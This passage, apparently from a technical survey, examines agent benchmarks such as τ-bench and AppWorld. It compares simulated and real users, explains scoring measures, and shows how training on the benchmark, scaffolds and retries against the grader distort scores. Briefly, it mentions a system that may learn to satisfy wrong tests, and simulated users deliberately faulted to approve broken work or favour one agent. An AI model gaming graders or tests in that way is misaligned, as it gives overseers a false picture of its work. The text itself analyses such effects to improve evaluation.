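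The drawback is that an agent could pester its supervisor and still get full marks. One task includes a question that the agent shouldn't ask, about whether to buy a coffee maker that already meets the supervisor's conditions. The supervisor replies that there was no need to ask, but the agent loses no marks for asking. But indiscriminate asking didn't help in practice, as some agents asked more questions than others and scored lower.

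### Checks on the simulated supervisor

If the supervisor's replies depended heavily on the language model that writes them, the benchmark would partly measure that model. Chen and colleagues ran the GPT-5.5 agent with three models as supervisor. The agent's I-TGC was 39.2 percent with GPT-4.1, 41.8 percent with GPT-5.5 and 44.5 percent with GPT-5.

Scores varied by 5.3 points across supervisor models. The paper calls this stable, and chance alone could explain much of the spread, since a score on 516 tasks has a standard error of about two points. But the spread is wider than the 2.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 in the main results, so small differences between agents are hard to interpret. Researchers need to use the same supervisor model when they compare scores.

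Chen and colleagues also read 312 of the supervisor's replies and judged whether a person with the same stored facts would have answered similarly. They found 4 wrong replies, or 1.3 percent. The replies came from tasks with a single problem, so this check doesn't cover combined tasks, where the supervisor must distinguish among more stored answers.

The error rate is much lower than those in τ²-bench, but the rates aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues counted wrong replies, while Barres and colleagues counted conversations with at least one error. τ²-bench's customers also have far more to do than answer a question. The stored facts also limit what the check can show. A simulated supervisor can give a correct reply every time and still be easier to work with than a person, because it never volunteers a detail, changes the subject or forgets what it ordered.

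## Comparisons of simulated users with real people

A simulated user is useful only if an agent's results with it predict the agent's results with people. Those results might predict the agent's success rate, so that an agent that completes 70 percent of tasks with simulated customers also completes about 70 percent with real ones. Or they might predict only how agents rank against each other. In early 2026, two research groups tested the first kind of prediction on τ-bench by replacing the simulated customers with people and keeping the agent, tasks and grading program the same.

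### Eighteen shop tasks in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first changed only the language model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, attempted all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks three times with each model. It passed 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the customer model therefore moved the agent's score by almost nine points. The agent may have scored highest with Sonnet 4.5 because that model plays a customer better or because it saw the tasks in training. The researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

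To choose 18 tasks for the comparison with people, the researchers had GPT-4o attempt each retail task five times, playing both agent and customer, and then picked three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five. They removed names and personality traits from the instructions. They then recruited nine groups of about 40 people each, except for one group for which they found only 22. Each person acted as the customer in four tasks, chatting with the GPT-4o agent, and τ-bench's usual program graded the outcome.

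Participants in the United States succeeded in 45.2 percent of attempts, compared with 50.0 percent for the simulated customer on the same tasks. Those averages are close, but they hide errors that cancel out. Seshadri and colleagues measured these with a version of *expected calibration error*, a statistic that normally shows whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right:

calibration error = Σᵢ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

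Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users on the same tasks, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A value of zero would mean that the two success rates are equal at every level.

The error was 15.1 points for the American participants. With people, the agent passed 30.8 percent of attempts on the three tasks that it never passed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0 percent on the tasks that it passed three times out of five with a simulated customer. In the comparison of younger participants across countries, the simulation also overestimated the agent's success on the easiest tasks.

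Chance explains some of this. A task that the agent passes one time in five still has about a 33 percent chance of failing five times in a row, so the "impossible" group probably included a few tasks that were merely hard, and new attempts at them would go better with any customer. The same effect makes the easiest tasks look easier than they are. This effect doesn't explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, because 60 percent is already near the agent's average for the whole shop. But the drop comes from only three tasks, and a single task that people found confusing could account for much of it.

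### Differences between groups of speakers

The American participants described themselves as either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The other participants were aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
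| Standard American English, 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55+ (22 people) | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of attempts by Standard American English speakers and 39.4 percent of attempts by AAVE speakers. The difference remained clear after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

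A single simulated customer produces a single score, which can't show that an agent serves some people worse than others. The cause of the gap between the two groups is less clear. Race and dialect coincide completely in this sample, so their effects can't be separated. The two groups wrote messages of about the same length, with similar rates of questions and polite phrases. However, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), in 39.0 percent of attempts compared with 25.2 percent for the other group.

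Specifying the simulated customer's background in the prompt didn't reliably reduce calibration error. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai, the error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points. The equivalent prompt for Kenya raised the error by 8.6 points, and the one for Nigeria barely changed it.

### All 165 tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used all 165 shop and airline tasks in τ-bench. The customers were played by 451 people in the United States, in three separate batches that each went through all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The same customers were also played by 31 language models. The agent was GPT-5.2.

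When real people played the user, the agent passed 63.6 percent of attempts. It scored higher with most of the 27 general-purpose models, up to 77.8 percent. It scored below the human figure with all four models trained specifically to imitate users or people. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the models' trouble following a complicated role, not to greater realism. One of these models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

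The simulated customers were more polite and more cooperative than people, and they gave more information at once. These are the shares of customer messages with each feature:

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change of approach, such as "let's try my email instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

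In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant, when asked for a name and postcode, typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an authentication error and later didn't know which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, gave the name and postcode, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

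Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. That is plausible, but they didn't test which of these habits raises the score, and there is another possible reason for the difference. A participant who misreads the instruction may ask for the wrong thing, get it, and fail the task because the final database doesn't match the answer key. A real customer can be confused about a shop's rules but is unlikely to be wrong about what they want, so the 63.6 percent score may understate how well the agent would do with real customers. The participants' verdicts partly fit this explanation. They considered the agent successful in 70.6 percent of the attempts that τ-bench marked as failures, or about a quarter of all conversations. Some of those verdicts will be wrong, though, since a customer is also pleased when an agent breaks a rule in their favour.

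### How the User-Sim Index works

To compare the 31 models, Zhou and colleagues built the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six parts:

USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100 × (1 − ECE) + 100 × (1 − MAE)) / 6

The four D terms compare behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how it handles clarification, and how it reacts when things go wrong. Each one averages several simple counts, such as the share of polite messages. If M is the model's value for a count and H the human value, the match is

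100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's rate of polite phrases is 49.0 percent and the human rate is 15.3 percent, which gives a match score of 47.6. ECE is the calibration error, calculated here with tasks sorted by the agent's average success across all the simulated customers, so luck affects the difficulty levels much less than it would with five attempts. MAE is the average difference between the model's and the participants' answers to a survey about the agent, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

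The table gives some of the results, with calibration error in percentage points. The first row compares the batches of people with one another.

| Customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 19.2 |

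No model scores close to real people on the index, and more capable models don't necessarily simulate customers more convincingly. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, 13 points more than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The last column is more relevant to whether a benchmark score predicts success with people, and simulated users look better by that measure. Two groups of people differ by 8.1 points, so that is a fairer baseline than zero for the 15.1 points that Seshadri and colleagues found. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the agent's success rates differed from the human ones only as much as two groups of people differ from each other, although that model ranks near the bottom of the index. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks higher but has four times the calibration error. A model can evidently write unlike a person and still produce about the same agent success rate as people do.

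The index also relies on matching words. To measure reactions to errors, it counts frustrated or accusing phrases anywhere in the conversation, whether or not the agent had made a mistake. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026), by a different team, tested such measures by planting ten kinds of fault in simulated users. Some were told to approve broken work, some were given a different goal, and some were made to favour one agent. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten. The paper's own measures detected all ten, though they were developed with these failures in mind. The simulated users were also building things such as websites and games with an agent, and faulty results are harder to detect from word counts in that work than in shop tasks.

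### Attempts at more realistic simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, push back and get annoyed at errors. Polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent measured for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, compared with 6 percent for people, and the calibration error grew from 18 to 29 points. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

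Other researchers have started from records of real conversations. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) at Google collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling the participants, the researchers sent about a fifth of the shopping tasks to an assistant designed to misread keywords and search poorly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how satisfied or frustrated they had been at every turn.

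Meshi and colleagues then compared three simulated shoppers, all using Gemini models. One had only written instructions, one also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and one was trained on the human conversations. The two that used human data behaved more like people on most measures, including message length and how often they accepted a recommendation. In a harder test, the researchers gave these two shoppers data only from conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had, while the shopper with only instructions stayed polite and patient.

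All three simulated users were easy to distinguish from real people. A classifier trained to tell human from simulated conversations was right 99 percent of the time, and even a simple one that looked only at single words and pairs of words reached 92 percent. The evidence about frustration is indirect, because a language model judged it from the transcripts. Its ratings agreed only weakly with what participants had reported about themselves, and human readers' ratings agreed no better.

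In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,275 behaviour profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots, then had language models use the profiles to play customers in τ-bench. In a separate test on 600 conversations, the profiles raised simulated users' match with real ones across five aspects of behaviour from 24.2 to 45.3 percent. *RealUserSim* reports that average task success on τ-bench fell by 3.2 to 3.5 percent when the simulated customers used these profiles.

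The simulated users' better match with real people is evidence of realism, although they still differed from real people more often than they matched them. The lower score alone doesn't show realism, because a customer model that fails to follow its instructions would also lower the score. People who chat with a general-purpose bot may also behave differently from people who want a refund.

Neither project shows how realistic a simulated user has to be, which Meshi and Goldman (2026) call an open question in a shorter account of ConvApparel. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a simulator by its usefulness instead of its realism. This means training assistants with different simulated users and measuring how well those assistants do with real people.

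### Flawed users, steady scores and rankings

Yao and colleagues defend τ-bench's imperfect simulated customers by arguing that real customers have gaps in their knowledge too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer for 62.2 percent of the failures with real people and the agent for 24.5 percent. With simulated customers, they blamed the customer for 40.0 percent and the agent for 48.9 percent. A flawless simulated customer would therefore be less realistic than a flawed one, but the existing ones have the wrong mix of flaws. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work mostly on the agent's own mistakes and could overlook how often the agent and real people misunderstand each other.

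A second defence applies to tightly controlled users such as AppWorld-UL's supervisor. They make results less variable, so researchers can detect smaller differences between agents. To see what this does and doesn't achieve, write an agent's measured score as

score = p + b + e

where p is its success rate with people, b is the bias from using a simulated user, and e is chance. More runs or a stricter script make e smaller. More runs leave b as it is, and a stricter script may increase it if it makes the user even less like a person.

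A comparison between two agents is unaffected by b if b is the same for both. It will differ if one agent does well only with customers who volunteer everything, while the other is good at getting information from people who don't. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether b differs between agents, because people dealt with only one agent in each study.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by how satisfied real users seemed, using about 1,000 sessions per agent with websites, games and other projects. They then ranked the same agents with each of six simulated users. The best simulated user put about 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as the real users did. The one whose behaviour was most lifelike in aggregate matched the real users on only about 26 pairs. A version of τ²-bench's simulated customer scored 33 out of 100 for agreement with the real ranking, compared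 with 57 for the best.

One example shows how a ranking of agents can go wrong. A user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced both images, and another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Agreement between several models acting as the user shows that a result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model, but not that the models behave like real people. The three models that Chen and colleagues tried as AppWorld-UL's supervisor all came from OpenAI and answered from the same stored facts, so they could agree closely without resembling any real supervisor. Models from different companies also have much in common, because their developers train them to be helpful assistants. The agent's score was too high with most of the general-purpose models in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues,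 so an average over them would be too high as well.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with real people as the users to see whether the ranking holds. This would cost less than replacing every simulated user with a person.

### Limits of the human studies

The participants in both τ-bench studies were acting as customers. They had no parcel to return and no money at stake, and their instructions told them what to want. A real customer might be angrier or more persistent, or might give up after two messages. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 to screen out conversations in which a participant had played the role badly. One of the researchers checked 51 of GPT-5's decisions and found that 6 of the 15 conversations it had rejected were acceptable. This screening removes careless participants,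 but it probably also removes some who are realistically confused.

Both studies were in English and covered only customer service, in a shop or an airline. They also used the original τ-bench, with its faulty answer keys. These keys affect results for both real and simulated customers, but not necessarily equally, because a key that accepts only one of several reasonable choices lowers the scores for customers who choose another.

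The agents were GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.2, which several newer generations have since surpassed. A stronger agent might recover more easily when a customer is vague or mistaken, which would narrow the gap between results with people and results with simulations. The gap could instead widen if a stronger agent passed nearly every task with cooperative simulated customers but still failed in difficult conversations with people.

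## Score comparisons between systems, and training on the benchmark

AppWorld's original tasks have no simulated user, so their scores should be easier to compare than τ-bench scores. The best agent of 2024 completed 48.8 percent of test-normal, the easier of AppWorld's two test sets. By October 2026, the best agent had scored above 90 percent on the two sets combined. But the systems behind these scores differ in much more than their language models, and some were trained on AppWorld.

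### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Princeton's *AppWorld Normal* lists 14 early agents, each with a single run. The best agent combined GPT-4o with *ReAct*, a simple scaffold in which the model writes a short thought and some code, reads the result and repeats. Running this agent on the 168 tasks cost $122. Three other GPT-4o agents scored between 32.1 and 44.6 percent, and one of them cost $20.

Researchers have since raised scores in two ways. One is to train a small open model for AppWorld. In 2025, ProST used successful runs as training examples and reached 46.4 percent on test-normal with three cooperating copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4. LOOP, from the same year, used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training makes the actions in its better attempts more likely. Pu and colleagues' method, CANOPY, also uses reinforcement learning. ESAT,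 from 2026, trained a model on generated tasks and imitated API responses without running AppWorld.

The other way is to leave the model unchanged and build more around it. IBM's CUGA divides the work among several agents. ASSAY, from *Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), selects written advice for each task. HCL-GP, from *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), writes one program for all three tasks of a scenario.

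The table gives scores for task goal completion (TGC):

| System | Model | Conditions | Test-normal | Test-challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, 2024 | GPT-4o | One run | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| LOOP | Qwen2.5-32B, trained | One run | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| CUGA | GPT-4.1 | One run | 73.2% | 57.6% |
| ESAT | Qwen3-14B, trained | Average of eight runs | 75.2% | 58.5% |
| CANOPY | Qwen3-14B, trained | One run, up to 100 turns | 86.9% | 67.6% |
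| ReAct, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One run, up to 40 turns | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| ASSAY | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One run, up to 40 turns | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| HCL-GP | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Three tasks at once, with retries after grading | 98.2% | 98.3% |

The newest scores come from *When Should Agents Think?*, which ran recent models with a ReAct-style scaffold in October 2026. GPT-5.5 completed 91.1 percent of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 87.7 percent, Kimi K3 80.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 78.8 percent. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 585, so these scores evidently pool the two test sets. Pooled the same way, CANOPY's two scores in the table come to 73.2 percent, so a general-purpose model can now beat it without an elaborate scaffold.

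A score of 91.1 percent leaves 52 of the 585 test tasks unsolved, and some of those may be faulty. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) left out 2 of the 57 development tasks because their definitions had bugs. At the same rate, about 20 of the test tasks would have bugs, although two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. HCL-GP passed all but 10 of the test tasks, so at most 10 are impossible to pass. But it could revise its programs after failing a task's tests, so it may have learned to satisfy tests that were wrong.

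### Why the table is not a ranking

CANOPY scored 86.9 percent on test-normal, three points, or five tasks, ahead of the Sonnet 4.5 ReAct agent. That score comes from the single run its developers submitted to AppWorld's public leaderboard, where it took first place in February 2026. In four other runs with the same limits, CANOPY averaged 83.2 percent, slightly below the ReAct agent, which had fewer than half as many turns.

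On test-challenge, the ReAct agent scored higher than CANOPY's single run. The comparison that Pu and colleagues published doesn't show this because it leaves Sonnet's test-challenge scores blank. It lists 70.3 and 75.3 percent as scenario scores (SGC) on test-normal, but Wang and colleagues report these numbers as TGC scores on test-challenge.

The abbreviation SGC adds to the confusion. Wang and colleagues define it as "sub-goal completion", which gives credit for parts of a task. They report an SGC of 91.9 percent and a TGC of 82.1 percent for GPT-5.4 on test-normal. SGC could not be higher than TGC if it meant completing whole scenarios. But GPT-4o's score in the same column is 32.1 percent, which is its scenario score on Princeton's page.

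HCL-GP's 98 percent comes from a different protocol. An agent normally gets one task and finishes it without learning its grade, but HCL-GP gets all three tasks of a scenario together. For a scenario about payments, Claude might write one Python function that takes the recipient, amount and note. The system runs the function with each task's details, and AppWorld's tests, which an assistant making real payments would not have, compare the result with the correct final state. If any of the three tasks fails, Claude gets feedback such as error messages and revises the function, with a limit of three rounds.

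HCL-GP also keeps learning during the test. It starts with a library of 159 pieces of reusable code from the training scenarios and adds more from the test scenarios it solves, so it can use checked solutions to earlier scenarios in later ones. Without the library, the same model completed 96.4 percent of test-normal and 83.2 percent of test-challenge. The library added about two points on test-normal and 15 on test-challenge.

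CANOPY's repeated runs suggest how much the retries raise scores. It averaged 83.2 percent on test-normal and 66.1 percent on test-challenge, but with four attempts at each task it completed 93.5 and 82.5 percent at least once. An agent that could check its grade and stop at the first success would get those higher scores without being any better at the tasks. HCL-GP scored close to that without its library, though its job is harder in one respect because a single program has to work for all three tasks.

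Some of HCL-GP's scores are also hard to attribute to a single model. The open model GPT-OSS 120B completed 62.5 percent of the test-normal tasks when it started with the library Claude had written, and none without the library.

### Training a model on 90 tasks

CANOPY starts from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. In each of 90 training steps, the model attempts each of the 90 training tasks 32 times, for a total of 2,880 attempts per task. The benchmark's own grader supplies the reward, which is 1 if an attempt passes every test for the task and 0 otherwise.

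The method compares attempts at the same task. If all 32 succeed or all fail, that task gives the model nothing to learn from at that step. When each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the probability that a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model completes a hard task 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34 percent with 8 attempts and 81 percent with 32. Earlier projects used groups of eight or fewer attempts, and LOOP dropped the hardest tasks because they seemed to harm training. When Pu and colleagues retrained their model with groups of eight, its test-normal score fell by 16.4 points. They note that this run also had a quarter as many attempts in total, so group size may not explain the whole drop.

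Training made a large difference. With up to 100 turns per task, these were the averages over four runs and the shares of tasks completed at least once:

| Model | Test-normal, average | Test-normal, at least once | Test-challenge, average | Test-challenge, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 32.4% | 58.9% | 19.7% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-14B with CANOPY | 83.2% | 93.5% | 66.1% | 82.5% |

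The trained model succeeded far more often in one attempt than the untrained model did in four. Pu and colleagues conclude that training added abilities and didn't just make the model more reliable at tasks it could already do. Four attempts are too few to settle that, because the untrained model might complete many more tasks if given a hundred attempts at each.

Other groups now use AppWorld in much the same way. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues trained eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model in parallel on the 90 tasks. They periodically replaced copies that had fallen well behind with better ones and varied the training settings. This gave higher average scores than eight separate training runs with the same computing time. They used the development tasks to decide which copies to keep, so scores on those tasks no longer measure performance on unfamiliar tasks.

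### Skill at operating apps, or familiarity with AppWorld

CANOPY's 50-point gain could mean that the model learned to operate apps in general or that it adapted to one simulator. AppWorld has conventions that an agent can learn once and use in every task, such as where to find passwords and how to format an answer.

To measure how much a little of this knowledge helps, Wang and colleagues wrote five short templates on tasks such as logging in, reading every page of a list and identifying a person across apps. Adding the templates, without training the model, raised GPT-5.1's score on test-normal from 61.9 to 67.9 percent. Most of the advice is sensible for any software, but they wrote it after studying the documentation and failed attempts at AppWorld's training tasks.

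CANOPY's scores also fall as the tasks differ more from its training tasks. At the limits used in training, the final model passed 99.7 percent of its attempts at the training tasks, 87.3 percent at the development tasks, 79.5 percent on test-normal and 54.6 percent on test-challenge. The decline is consistent with adaptation to familiar tasks, but differences in difficulty could also explain part of it.

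The untrained model also did worse on test-challenge, so measuring the gain over its scores roughly corrects for the difference in difficulty. With the higher limits, training added 50.8 points on test-normal and 46.4 on test-challenge. Most of the improvement carried over to a test set with Amazon and Gmail, which the training tasks never use, so the model must have learned more than the individual functions of Spotify or Venmo.

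ESAT's results also show that most of the gain doesn't require thousands of attempts against the real tests. ESAT started from the same Qwen3-14B model and reached 75.2 percent on test-normal and 58.5 percent on test-challenge without training in AppWorld itself. But its generated examples could still have taught the model how AppWorld's APIs behave.

Another comparison covers models not trained specifically for AppWorld. Wang and colleagues ran most of the agents below, using ReAct for AppWorld and τ-bench's own function-calling agent for τ-bench's shop tasks. They took GPT-4o's AppWorld scores from the public leaderboard.

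| Model | Test-normal | Test-challenge | Difference | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.9% | 70.3% | 13.6 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 81.1% | 1.0 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.1% | 47.0% | 22.1 | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 50.4% | 16.3 | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.9% | 52.5% | 9.4 | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 30.2% | 18.6 | 60.3% |

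CANOPY's average drops by 17.1 points between the two test sets, well within the range for these models, so the gap alone doesn't suggest that CANOPY depends unusually heavily on familiar apps. GPT-5.4's result shows that an agent's score need not drop much on the longer tasks.

But Amazon and Gmail in AppWorld share their conventions with the other seven apps, so no result on test-challenge can fully separate general skill from familiarity with the simulator. Running the trained model on a different tool-use benchmark would be a better test. Pu and colleagues report no such result. They applied the same training principles to software repair, where Qwen3.5-9B improved from 31.3 to 47.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. But they trained that model separately on repair tasks, so the result supports the method without showing that practice in AppWorld helps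 elsewhere.

The last column of the table gives some reason to think AppWorld measures more than familiarity with the benchmark. The seven models rank similarly on AppWorld and in τ-bench's shop, even though one test requires code and the other a conversation with a customer. This relationship might not hold for a model trained on one of the two. CANOPY's average on test-normal is slightly higher than GPT-5.4's score, but a shop owner can't infer from this that CANOPY would handle returns as well as GPT-5.4.

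It is also hard to tell which models have been trained on the benchmark and which haven't. AppWorld's training tasks are public, and the developer of a commercial model may have used them or similar simulated apps. Someone who only has access to the finished model can't check.

### Changing the scaffold

Chen and colleagues ran the same models with two scaffolds on AppWorld-UL, the version in which agents have to question their supervisor. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 48.6 percent of tasks when it wrote code and 27.3 percent when it called functions. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 41.8 and 24.2 percent. The gap for Opus was widest on tasks that were impossible as first stated, where it scored 61.8 percent with code and 25.5 percent with function calls, possibly because the function-calling agent has to choose its APIs at the start, before it learns that the original plan won't work.

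The choice mattered much less for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its scores on the four kinds of task combine to about 28 percent with code and 26 percent with function calls. GPT-5.5 was about 13 points ahead with code and slightly behind with function calls. The function-calling gap is small enough to be chance, but a developer who tested only function calling would have missed GPT-5.5's lead with code.

A scaffold can also include advice from earlier tasks. In ASSAY, a model first writes a library of "skills", short rules drawn from its attempts at training tasks. Wang and colleagues then run 15 development tasks with 12 random selections from the library and compare the success rate with and without each rule. On a new task, the agent gets the library without any rules that seemed to lower the success rate on similar development tasks.

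In one test task, the agent had to buy a coffee grinder that would fit a small countertop. Without any advice, it ignored the size limit. It failed again with the full library of advice, which included an irrelevant rule about checking Spotify playback, but succeeded after ASSAY removed that rule and one other. Across test-challenge, an unfiltered library lowered GPT-5.1's score from 52.5 to 49.9 percent, and ASSAY raised it to 66.4 percent. These GPT-5.1 figures need some caution, because the paper's breakdown by difficulty puts all three levels above 66.4 percent, and an overall score can't be lower than the score at every level. GPT-5.4 gained only 4.3 points on the same tasks, from a much higher starting score.

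Even two scaffolds with the same name can differ. Sohrabi and colleagues quote results for Claude Opus 4.5 with five scaffolds, ranging from 61 percent with ReAct to 70 percent with Smolagents. All five are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of 100 tasks, so chance could account for much of that range. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between Opus 4.5's 61 percent with ReAct and the 83.9 percent that Sonnet 4.5 scored on test-normal with another version of ReAct. The prompt, the limits or the selection of tasks may explain that gap.

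### Changing the turn limit

An agent that runs out of turns fails, even if it was close to finishing. Pu and colleagues trained CANOPY with a limit of 50 turns and about 32,000 tokens per attempt, then tested it both at that limit and at 100 turns and about 61,000 tokens. With the higher limit, its average rose from 54.6 to 66.1 percent on test-challenge but only from 79.5 to 83.2 percent on test-normal, presumably because fewer of the test-normal tasks need the extra turns or tokens. The untrained model also improved on test-normal, from 22.8 to 32.4 percent.

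The extra turns may not have caused all of the improvement. In the runs with higher limits, the researchers also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, from 0.9 to 0.6. They didn't test the two changes separately.

Raising the limit eventually stops helping. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, varied the number of turns allowed on AppWorld and found that success rose at first and then levelled off. They therefore adjust the limit during training to fit the model's own successful attempts. The target is

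K = P₉₀ + Δ

where P₉₀ is the length within which 90 percent of recent successful attempts finished, and Δ is a small margin for longer ones. The useful limit depends on both the tasks and the agent's ability. A limit of 40 turns might be ample for one agent and cut another off halfway through its work, so giving every agent the same number doesn't guarantee an equal test of their abilities.

Problems with the server that runs the simulator can affect scores as much as any of these choices. Before Pu and colleagues stabilized their server, training runs stalled at about 47 percent because the simulated apps sometimes became corrupted without producing an error. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73 to 74 percent.

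### Scores listed under a model's name

An AppWorld score depends on the model, scaffold, budget and protocol, and on any training the model has had on the benchmark. A list that gives only the model's name can be badly misleading. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* lists Qwen3-14B at 73.2 percent and GPT-4.1 at 62.1 percent, which makes a small open model look better at these tasks than a much larger commercial one. The 73.2 percent is CANOPY's score over both test sets, after training on the benchmark. Without that training, Qwen3-14B averages about 23 percent. GPT-4.1's figure matches results from the CUGA scaffold, and with plain ReAct it would be about 55 percent.

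The same page lists the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 27.0 percent and the August version at 47.4 percent. The May figure equals the average score of the four GPT-4o agents on Princeton's pages. The best of those agents completed 35.6 percent of the tasks in the two sets. The August figure matches the result of a single agent that received worked examples chosen for each task. Much of the apparent improvement between the two versions could therefore come from the scaffold rather than the model.

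## Repeated runs and analyses of failed attempts

Most of the AppWorld scores above come from a single run, so they don't show how consistent an agent is. An agent that scores 66 percent might complete the same two thirds of the tasks every time, or it might have a two-in-three chance of completing each task. A business could give the first agent only the requests it handles well, but the second might fail on any request. Researchers distinguish the two by running every task several times from the same starting state.

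### How to calculate pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench. This measure is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure *pass@k*, from research on code generation, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Now pick k of the n attempts at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. Of the C(n, k) possible selections, C(c, k) contain only successes and C(n − c, k) contain only failures. This gives

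pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is zero if the agent had fewer than k successes.

In an example with three tasks, four attempts at each, and k = 2, each task has six possible pairs of attempts. One task has two successes, so one of its pairs contains both successes, one contains both failures, and the other four contain a success and a failure.

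| Task | Successes in four attempts | One attempt succeeds | Both of two succeed | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | pass^1 = 0.50 | pass^2 = 0.39 | pass@2 = 0.61 |

Pass^k and pass@k differ only because of task B. As k grows, pass^k falls towards the share of tasks that the agent always completes, and pass@k rises towards the share that it can complete at all.

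Pass@k is a reasonable measure when a programmer can generate twenty programs and use a good set of tests to find one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as issuing airline refunds, where the agent has only one chance with each customer.

If a thousand customers each make one request, however, the expected number of failures depends only on pass^1, so two agents with the same pass^1 fail the same number of customers on average. pass^k adds information about whether the failures are predictable. A company that knows which requests its agent always gets wrong can send those to its staff.

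### Twenty attempts at 507 tasks

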